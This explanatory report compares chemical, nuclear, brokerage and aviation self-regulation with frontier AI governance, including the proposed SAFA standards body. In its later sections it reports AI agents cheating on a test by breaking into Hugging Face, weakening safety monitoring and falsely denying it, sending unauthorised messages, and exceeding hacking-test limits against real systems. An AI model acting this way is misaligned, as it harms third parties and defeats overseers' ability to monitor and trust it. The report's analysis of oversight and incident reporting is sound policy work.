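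The codes specified what kinds of work companies had to do but not how much pollution they had to cut. Each company set its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement for an "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Nobody from outside had to check compliance. Each member assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

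The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### Did members pollute less?

The United States has required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, so researchers could compare members with other companies. King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they expected from a plant of its size and type.

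Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as would be expected if they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, measured by their emissions relative to similar plants. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period.

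After the programme started, the yearly rate at which companies cut their toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about two among members. This difference remained under the stricter control. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so an association that looked only at its own members' progress could easily have concluded that the programme was working.

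This comparison can still mislead because companies chose whether to join, and those that joined may have been the ones that found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in the published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at a company's other plants. For example, if local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too, but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. Comparing plants whose membership differs because of pressure on other plants is closer to a fair experiment.

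They applied this method and a related one to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not spread to its other plants. If it did, members should look cleaner than the programme had made them, so such spreading is unlikely to explain the increase.

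### Why would joining make a company worse?

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways industry self-regulation programmes go wrong. Companies with poor records join to improve their image, a form of adverse selection. Members promise more than they do because nobody checks, a form of moral hazard. Companies also free-ride on the better reputation that others earn.

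These problems explain why members might do no better than other companies. King and Lenox suggest that members might do worse because membership hides poor performers. Without a common programme, companies would respond to public anger in different ways, and outsiders could tell which ones were serious. When they all display the same symbol, the worst ones are harder to identify and feel less pressure.

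Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned government inspections of workplace safety than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. If governments treat membership as evidence of good behaviour, a weak programme can reduce total oversight.

The record on accidents is better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a figure of only 0.66, or about 15% from the same starting point. Even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

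One possible reason the same programme reduced accidents but increased pollution is that the two harm different people. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, and it makes the news. Routine emissions mostly harm people nearby, who may never learn what made them ill. A company can therefore use good advice from its peers to prevent accidents and still have little reason to spend money on reducing emissions.

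### Did outside audits help?

From 2005 the association required every member to have an independent firm certify its management system, with the first audits due by the end of 2007. This was the obvious remedy for the problems King and Lenox had found. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King lists impartial checks, outside pressure and a forum for revising the rules among the features that effective programmes share.

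The audits do not seem to have made much difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Neither result proves that the audits had no effect, but the studies would probably have detected a large improvement.

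An earlier draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) suggests why. The auditors certify that a company has a system for setting goals and checking its progress, but they don't require it to reach any particular level of pollution. The draft also reports that government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original codes by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left the programme with less to add.

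### How closely does frontier AI resemble either industry?

AI developers share some conditions with the nuclear utilities, but more of them with the chemical companies.

| Condition | US nuclear utilities | US chemical companies | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for customers | Little, since most were regional monopolies | Strong | Strong |
| Number of firms | 26 in about 2010 | About 1,500 | A few leaders, with others close behind |
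| Technology | A few well-known designs | Varied, but much of it mature | Changes within months |
| What outsiders can see | Accidents and shutdowns | Toxic emissions, in a public database | Releases, but little of what happens inside companies |
| Government regulator | Licenses reactors and can shut them | Inspects plants and restricts some emissions | None with powers like the NRC's |
| Checks on members | INPO staff and peers from other utilities | Members' own reports, then audits from 2005 | Outside evaluators at some companies |
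| Penalty for doing badly | Low grades, dearer insurance and a report to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | None in the joint pledges |

Competition is probably the most important difference between AI and nuclear power. A utility's customers could not switch to a safer utility, so its neighbours did not gain from its troubles or lose by helping it. OpenAI's customers, however, can switch to Anthropic or Google. In the earlier example, an accident at one utility cost each of the others $100 million. If an accident at one AI developer led to new rules that cost a rival $100 million, but also brought that rival $200 million of extra business, the rival would be better off.

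This changes for a disaster bad enough to turn people against AI in general, because there would then be little business to win. Shared reputation therefore gives AI developers a better reason to cooperate to prevent catastrophes than to prevent ordinary failures. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins fall in between. They strengthened the case for an Australian law that could bind every developer, but there is no sign that they made customers give up on AI.

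Competition also makes peer inspection harder. An engineer from one utility could inspect another's plant without learning much that would help take its customers, but a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI might learn how to train a better model. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Oil & Gas Journal similarly noted that oil companies had trade secrets to protect and worried more about competition law than regulated utilities did.

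AI changes much faster than reactors do, so a standard for AI agents might be out of date within months, whereas INPO could spend years refining its advice about a few designs. But much of what INPO inspects is how people work, such as whether staff report problems and whether managers act on them, and that part would carry over well to AI. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an experienced inspector who had never trained a model could have asked who at OpenAI was responsible for following up the first signs of trouble.

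A harder problem is that outsiders often cannot see AI developers' failures. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI. It acknowledges the objection that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, and replies that its comparison is with power stations. That answers only part of the objection, since a power station is also a fixed object that inspectors can find and count, unlike copies of an open-weight model.

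King and Lenox needed the emissions reports that the law required from every large chemical plant to show that Responsible Care had disappointed. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no public record of how often each company's agents escape their test environments or attack somebody's computers, so a joint safety programme among AI developers could do as badly as Responsible Care without anyone being able to prove it.

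### Which chemical-industry weaknesses does AI share?

Like the chemical industry's codes, the Seoul commitments leave each company to set its own limits and judge itself. The White House accord adds outside auditors. If an auditor confirms only that a company has set up its safety-monitoring team, the audit may achieve as little as Responsible Care certification did for chemicals. It would be more useful to release some misbehaving test agents inside the company and count how many the team catches.

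So far, poor performers joining the Frontier Model Forum to appear responsible seems a smaller problem than developers staying out, such as xAI and the Chinese developers. The Forum's members have disclosed more about their safety work than other companies have. But if governments or customers began to treat membership as proof of safety, careless developers would have a good reason to join, and the Forum would need a way to reject or expel them.

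The small number of leading developers is an advantage, because three chief executives could meet and look at one another's grades more easily than 26 could. Trout thinks the Forum might be the beginning of something like INPO but still has "a very long way to go". Trout wants governments to require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from an insurer they own together, which would then inspect them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not pay for the research.

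Private grades would put some pressure on a chief executive who cared what rivals thought. Philadelphia Electric's managers withstood such pressure for more than two years, even though they had no competitors trying to take their customers. A developer that expected to win the AI race might care even less about a bad grade. If it ignored the grade, an inspector would have no AI licensing agency to turn to.

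INPO now faces a test closer to the situation in AI, because new companies designing smaller and more advanced reactors are competing for investors and customers. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several of them were reluctant to join INPO. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). If most of the others follow, that will be the first good evidence that INPO's methods can work among competing start-ups.

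## Could AI developers regulate themselves as US brokers do?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers, the firms that buy and sell investments for the public. It writes rules for these firms, fines those that break them, and can expel a firm. This gives it more power of its own than the private inspectors of American nuclear plants, who needed a federal agency to shut down a dangerous reactor. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body similar to FINRA for AI, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

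### Where FINRA gets its power

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in reserve. The Maloney Act later extended this arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to FINRA's predecessor. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that the government "would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as quoted in a Cato Institute history of the system. Self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. The SEC now approves FINRA's rules and can add to them or strike them out.

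This makes FINRA a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under powers and oversight set by law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that Congress has also used this model for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. Brokerages must join FINRA, and they can't move to a more lenient body because it is the only registered association of its kind. Its opponents complain about this in a lawsuit described in Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire*.

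FINRA's staff examine brokers' conduct and bring charges, and FINRA also rules on contested cases. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication* counts it among a handful of self-regulatory bodies that make rules, enforce them and judge cases. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The industry funds FINRA, but public governors outnumber industry governors on its board 12 to 10. A public governor can't have a significant business relationship with a member firm.

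FINRA's fines can be modest. In July 2026 the online brokerage Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 over claims that it had not properly reviewed the quality of its customers' share trades, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*. Expulsion from FINRA is far more serious, because almost no brokerage can do business without belonging to it.

### Is FINRA too weak or too strong?

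Many of FINRA's critics think it goes easy on the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving brokerages better than investors, and that whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

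The consulting firm SLCG checked how FINRA was using a new power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which would warn investors. SLCG searched public records for complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. FINRA had applied it to none in the first year. SLCG advises firms that litigate over investments, so it may be inclined to find fault, but that bias would not easily explain a count of zero.

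Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private company. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the newspaper had called such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state" a year earlier. Both complaints can be right, because a large brokerage can easily pay a fine that would hurt a small one, but expulsion would ruin either.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

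The most important legal challenge to FINRA comes from Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA fined $2.3 million and ordered out of the industry in March 2022. Alpine argued that a private body can't use this much government power. One of its arguments concerns the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution. Under that clause, the president must appoint officials who exercise significant federal power, usually with the Senate's consent, though in some cases a court or department head can appoint them. FINRA's officials aren't appointed in any of these ways.

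In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) notes that the court left the Appointments Clause question open. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, and FINRA proposed changing its expulsion rules to comply with the ruling.

The case then went back to a district court in Washington, where FINRA won on seven of eight counts in April 2026. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that the judge considered FINRA a private body under sufficient SEC oversight. The judge said Alpine's remaining claim, that firms facing penalties have a right to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).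 Alpine planned to appeal, as Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports.

FINRA therefore still operates with most of its powers, but its lack of juries could cause it legal trouble. In June 2026 another appeals court ruled against a brokerage owner who claimed to be beyond FINRA's reach, but raised its own doubts about the lack of juries, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). Morgan (2026) goes further in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, arguing that an AI version would be unconstitutional because FINRA is. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument in court. The April ruling is evidence against that view, though higher courts could still disagree.

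### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA. The US government would oversee the body, and the industry would provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would use a regularly updated set of tests to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States.

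Hassabis's rivals welcomed the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and David Sacks, who has generally opposed licensing AI, also saw merit in it. The three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that their heads each proposed a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

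The government seemed interested too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Developers had a reason to welcome the plan, because a permanent regulator might at least be more predictable than the government had been in June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its best models.

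OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Almost everything else known about SAFA comes from one news outlet's unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies now planned to create the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

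The plan changed after a draft executive order for a body with federal oversight did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李's Chinese account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did more.

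SAFA would reportedly have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the developers' earlier voluntary pledges into specific standards
- deciding who is qualified to audit a developer

The third task could fix a weakness of the pledges, which is that each company often decides for itself what they require. The fourth task may come too late to influence the first audits. The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, so they will probably choose auditors before SAFA can say what makes one competent.

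The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group reportedly doubted that it had enough resources.

No launch appears to have been announced by early December 2026, and SAFA has no publicly named leader. Candidates discussed in September included Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, but this too is second-hand. According to 李, nobody had formally contacted some of the other candidates.

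The table compares FINRA with the plan for SAFA as it stood in the September reports.

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Federal statute | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Voluntary, on terms not yet settled |
| Approval of rules | The SEC approves them and can change them | No government approval planned |
| Checks on members | FINRA's own examiners | Outside testers and auditors, and perhaps SAFA's own tests |
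| Penalties | Fines and expulsion | None announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None announced |
| Funding | The industry | Not announced, though Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Not announced |

SAFA would be a form of industry self-regulation rather than a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, because it lacks FINRA's legal powers and public oversight. It might still write better standards than any company has written alone.

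### What could SAFA do to a company that leaves?

Suppose SAFA's testers find a problem in a member's new model and ask for two more months of safety work. The delay would cost the company $2 billion in sales. If it leaves SAFA and releases the model anyway, it loses only $500 million from customers who insist on SAFA's approval, so it does better by leaving.

A brokerage in the same position would lose nearly all its business. Hassabis's original plan would eventually have put AI developers in that position too, by barring models that failed its review from the American market. SAFA, as reported, includes no such ban. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that Hassabis's plan needed a clear and precise route from voluntary to compulsory rules, and that criticism applies more strongly to SAFA.

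SAFA would still have some influence over a company that left. It could publicly withdraw its approval and explain why, which would worry customers such as banks and hospitals if they trusted its judgement. Insurers might also charge more for an unapproved model. This pressure would be weakest in SAFA's first years, before its approval has a reputation, and could grow as more buyers come to expect approval.

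Members could also sign contracts that make leaving expensive. For example, each could deposit $2 billion that it would forfeit if it withdrew during a dispute. Leaving would then cost the company in the example $2.5 billion, more than the $2 billion it would lose by staying. Fines on FINRA's scale would do very little, because one as large as Alpine's would equal less than half an hour of Anthropic's recent revenue. None of the reports on SAFA mentions deposits or fines. A contract to delay releases would also carry a serious risk under competition law.

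These contracts would bind only the companies that signed them. SAFA could do less to a developer that never joined, because it would have no approval to withdraw. Its members could refuse to deal with that developer, and Google could withhold the computing power it sells. But rivals that jointly refuse to supply a competitor risk an antitrust lawsuit, and the developer might be a careful company that simply disliked SAFA's terms.

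A government could make refusal more costly without passing a new law. Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy only models that meet standards approved by CAISI. This would matter to a company that wants government contracts, but not to one that gives its models away or sells mainly abroad.

Companies' freedom to leave SAFA would also affect how it treats those that stay. If Google, OpenAI or Anthropic left, SAFA would lose one of its three founders and probably much of its money. Its managers would know this when they judged a founder's model, and they might be lenient to keep the company from leaving. Critics accuse FINRA of being soft on its largest members even though those members can't leave, so SAFA would be under more pressure to be lenient than FINRA is.

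### Why real power would need a government

Giving SAFA power like FINRA's would solve much of the problem of members leaving, but it would also bring FINRA's legal problems. A private body that publishes voluntary standards doesn't need officials appointed by the president. If it could keep a company out of the market, it would need public supervision and probably a way for the company to appeal to a public agency, as the Alpine ruling shows.

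The Cato Institute thinks this tension would slowly turn an AI version of FINRA into an ordinary federal regulator. Companies would demand protection from the new body's decisions, Congress would add approvals and appeals, and the body would lose the speed that was its main advantage. The SEC's growing control over brokers' self-regulation since 1934 supports this prediction, although FINRA still does much of the daily work of overseeing brokers.

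Cato instead proposes several private evaluators, each supervised by an agency that knows its subject. An evaluator for hacking risks could answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Private experts would write and run the tests, but a government agency would either make decisions to block a model or review them before they take effect.

This would put the most coercive decisions in public hands, but AI failures don't always fit one subject. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, so an evaluator of hacking skill might have missed why they attacked. Cato would have CAISI set common minimum requirements, which could help close such gaps.

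### Would SAFA's rules favour its founders?

Sacks called the September appeals for a slowdown a bid for regulatory capture. The charge is more pressing for SAFA, because three market leaders would write standards that their competitors might one day have to meet. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense.

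The main economic argument is about fixed costs. Thomas estimates that a skilled AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year, so a team of 50 to handle tests and audits would cost $50 million a year. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $46 billion a year, which was Anthropic's pace in one quarter of 2026. For a start-up earning $200 million a year, it is 25%. A rule that costs both companies the same amount could drive the start-up out of the market, even if nobody intended it to.

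Open-weight developers face an additional problem because, unlike companies that run their models only on their own computers, they can't repair a flaw in copies that other people have downloaded. If SAFA required developers to fix any serious flaw within a week, an open-weight developer could not comply, however much it spent. Some people reportedly fear that SAFA would make it hard for open-source developers to take part in setting standards.

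Dario Amodei of Anthropic replies that his proposals put the burden on frontier companies and spare smaller ones. The details partly support him. Anthropic's proposal, as Thomas describes it, would cover developers based on their finances. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and SAFA reportedly doesn't expect to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers at first. A start-up that never approaches the frontier would therefore face little burden.

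Amodei's reply is less convincing for a start-up that is catching up. The start-up would pay nothing until it became a serious competitor to Anthropic, and then it would pay the full cost. Thomas thinks taking part would cost little compared with training a frontier model. That is probably true today, but if training gets cheaper and nobody updates the threshold, many smaller companies could cross it.

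Another possible reply is that companies already influence AI policy heavily, but out of sight. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that a self-regulatory organisation would replace opaque lobbying with a formal, public process that includes the government and other outsiders. This is a good defence of a supervised body, but SAFA's founders plan one without government oversight, and they could also keep lobbying.

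Rules can also favour the founders by being too lax, and FINRA's record suggests this is more likely than rules that are too strict. A weak standard might not keep many competitors out, but it would leave the public at risk while the founders advertised their models as approved. The worst standard would combine expensive paperwork with easy tests, because it would burden newcomers without making anyone safer.

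### Which design would settle the question?

SAFA's thresholds will be the earliest evidence of whom it serves. If a small company trained a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's best, a threshold based on revenue might exempt the model, although a break-in does the same damage whatever the developer's size. A threshold based on tests of hacking ability would cover it. Critics could call that unfair to small companies, but it would be easier to defend as protection for the public. Thomas proposes starting with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, which few existing models exceed, and later replacing it with tests of capability.

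Who sets the threshold matters at least as much. Thomas would leave it to the supervising agency, because established companies have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. SAFA would reportedly set the threshold itself. If it does, one sign of capture would be SAFA changing the threshold to include a close competitor without new evidence of danger.

The voting rule is harder to choose. If each of the three founding companies had one vote, majority rule would let any two impose a standard on the third. Google and Anthropic already depend on each other commercially, so OpenAI might distrust their joint votes. Unanimity would let the least careful company veto anything stricter than it wanted. Outside governors could break such deadlocks. Thomas wants them to outnumber the industry's governors by two or three, and wants all member developers to elect the industry's governors once there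 are enough members.

A board with a majority of outsiders may not stay independent of the industry. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy mention concern about "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. If just one public governor on FINRA's board came to side with the industry, the outsiders would lose their majority. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that the founders can't dismiss an outside member who votes against them.

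Nguyen and colleagues consider industry money a danger in itself. They compare it to the funding of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. If a developer chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor could likewise be tempted to soften its report to win the next contract. Nguyen and colleagues want money from outside the industry to pay for writing standards, and AI companies to pay for shared testing equipment. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access to models, including models used only inside a company, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

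Thomas instead proposes a charge on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to their customers. This would spread the cost roughly in proportion to use and raise far more than donations are likely to. It would also give each developer less power over the budget, though Google would still have some influence because it sells computing power as well as building models.

| Design choice | Evidence that SAFA favours its founders | Evidence that it serves the public |
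|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Founders set it and change it as rivals catch up | Outsiders set it according to the danger a model poses |
| Votes | Each founder keeps a permanent seat or a veto | Members elect the industry's seats, and outsiders hold the majority |
| Funding | Founders can withhold money, or every member pays the same fee | Payments last several years and rise with a company's size |
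| Outside members | Founders choose them and can dismiss them | They have fixed terms and include open-weight developers and public-interest groups |

SAFA could give open-weight developers seats and still treat their models differently from others. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so stricter testing before its release may be reasonable. An outright ban would be harder to justify if it covered a model that could do no more harm than a closed model SAFA had approved. Once SAFA opens, researchers could check for this kind of bias by comparing its decisions on founders' and outsiders' models that had similar test results and safeguards. SAFA would need to publish those results, including any that reflect badly on Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

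## How can rivals check one another and learn from one another's failures?

Aviation is a closer guide than nuclear power to what AI developers might manage, because airlines tell one another about their mistakes even though they compete hard for the same passengers. American nuclear utilities had few competitors when they began inspecting one another's plants.

The practice grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what a controller had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

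### How airlines share their mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began asking for reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the job and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works in four steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of an error or a hazard.
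2. Analysts with long experience in aviation read it, and may call the reporter to ask for more detail.
3. They strip out anything that could identify the reporter, and return the slip bearing the reporter's name as proof of filing.
4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and adds the anonymous account to a public database.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it. It can still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter filed within ten days, had not broken the rule on purpose and had a clean record for the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports, but they can't show how often a given error happens because nobody knows how many errors go unreported.

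The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in the late 1990s, brings airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA together to decide what to do about such hazards. Its analysts studied past accidents, identified the most common kinds, such as crews flying a working aircraft into the ground, and compared possible remedies by how many deaths each might prevent. Members then voluntarily adopted the best remedies. The target was to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and by 2007 the risk had fallen by 83%.

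The team doesn't deserve all the credit. Better ground-warning equipment was already being introduced, and two crashes in 1996 had killed 340 people, making the starting point look unusually bad. But the airlines clearly thought the work was worth continuing. Since 2007 they have also pooled data from their flight recorders through a nonprofit, MITRE. An airline can compare its own rate of, say, unstable landings with the industry's, but it can't see which rivals are worse.

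### What the 737 MAX slipped through

In 2011 American Airlines was about to order hundreds of Airbus's new fuel-efficient A320neos. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but that would have taken years, so it put larger engines on its old 737 instead. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and allowed a single sensor to trigger it.

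Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to switch to the new model without training pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required that training. The pilots' manual left MCAS out.

Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. In a 2016 company survey, which a US House committee later made public, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Some key FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development.

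A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The day before the first crash, a different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, but they left important details out of their written report. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed, but it let the planes keep flying until after the second crash.

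Pooled flight data could not have revealed a flaw in software that had not yet flown. Someone independent had to examine the plane while Boeing was still designing it, but the people best placed to do so were paid by Boeing. AI developers need both a way to share what has already gone wrong and outsiders who can examine what a competitor is building.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

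AI developers came closest to inspecting one another directly in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI ran its safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company used the other's ordinary programming interface, with some external safeguards relaxed so that the testers could see how the model itself behaved. Neither company saw the other's training methods or unreleased models.

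Anthropic tested the models in long, simulated high-stakes situations. According to VentureBeat, o3 was better aligned than Claude, and reasoning models in general resisted jailbreaks well. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and got more wrong.

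A company that designs a test may unconsciously train its models to do well on it, so a rival's test can catch problems that the company's own test misses. According to Anthropic, comparing findings also helps because there are far too many possible scenarios for one research team to explore.

Each company gave up little by taking part, since any customer could already use the models. The exercise also depended on goodwill. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, though Anthropic said safety testing could continue. Tests of finished products would not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents responsible were running inside OpenAI.

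### Who reports AI incidents, and to whom?

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June, so competitors waited months to learn from them. On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

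On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and they did have access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company then found a fourth case. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

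The prospect of an outside reader therefore led to the discovery of an incident before METR had read anything. All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. If that partner also works for other developers, those developers need to know exactly what went wrong with the set-up, and a company's general description of the incident may not be enough.

Sometimes an outsider is the first to report a failure. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and has since stopped doing so. The institute was partly admitting a weakness in its own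 method, and a good reporting system encourages such admissions.

These disclosures are useful, but OpenAI and Anthropic each decide what counts as an incident, when to publish it and how much to explain. In aviation, by contrast, a pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline. The AI companies' reports also name the company and give it no immunity, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer silence. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another privately, but the Forum belongs to the companies and is not a neutral recipient.

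Copying NASA's system would not be easy. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of a strange agent could identify its maker even with the names removed. Aviation's immunity also covers near misses but not accidents, so it would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. It might have helped in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed the agents' unauthorised messages and nobody outside the company had yet been hurt. A neutral body that heard about the messages then could have warned other developers weeks before the attack.

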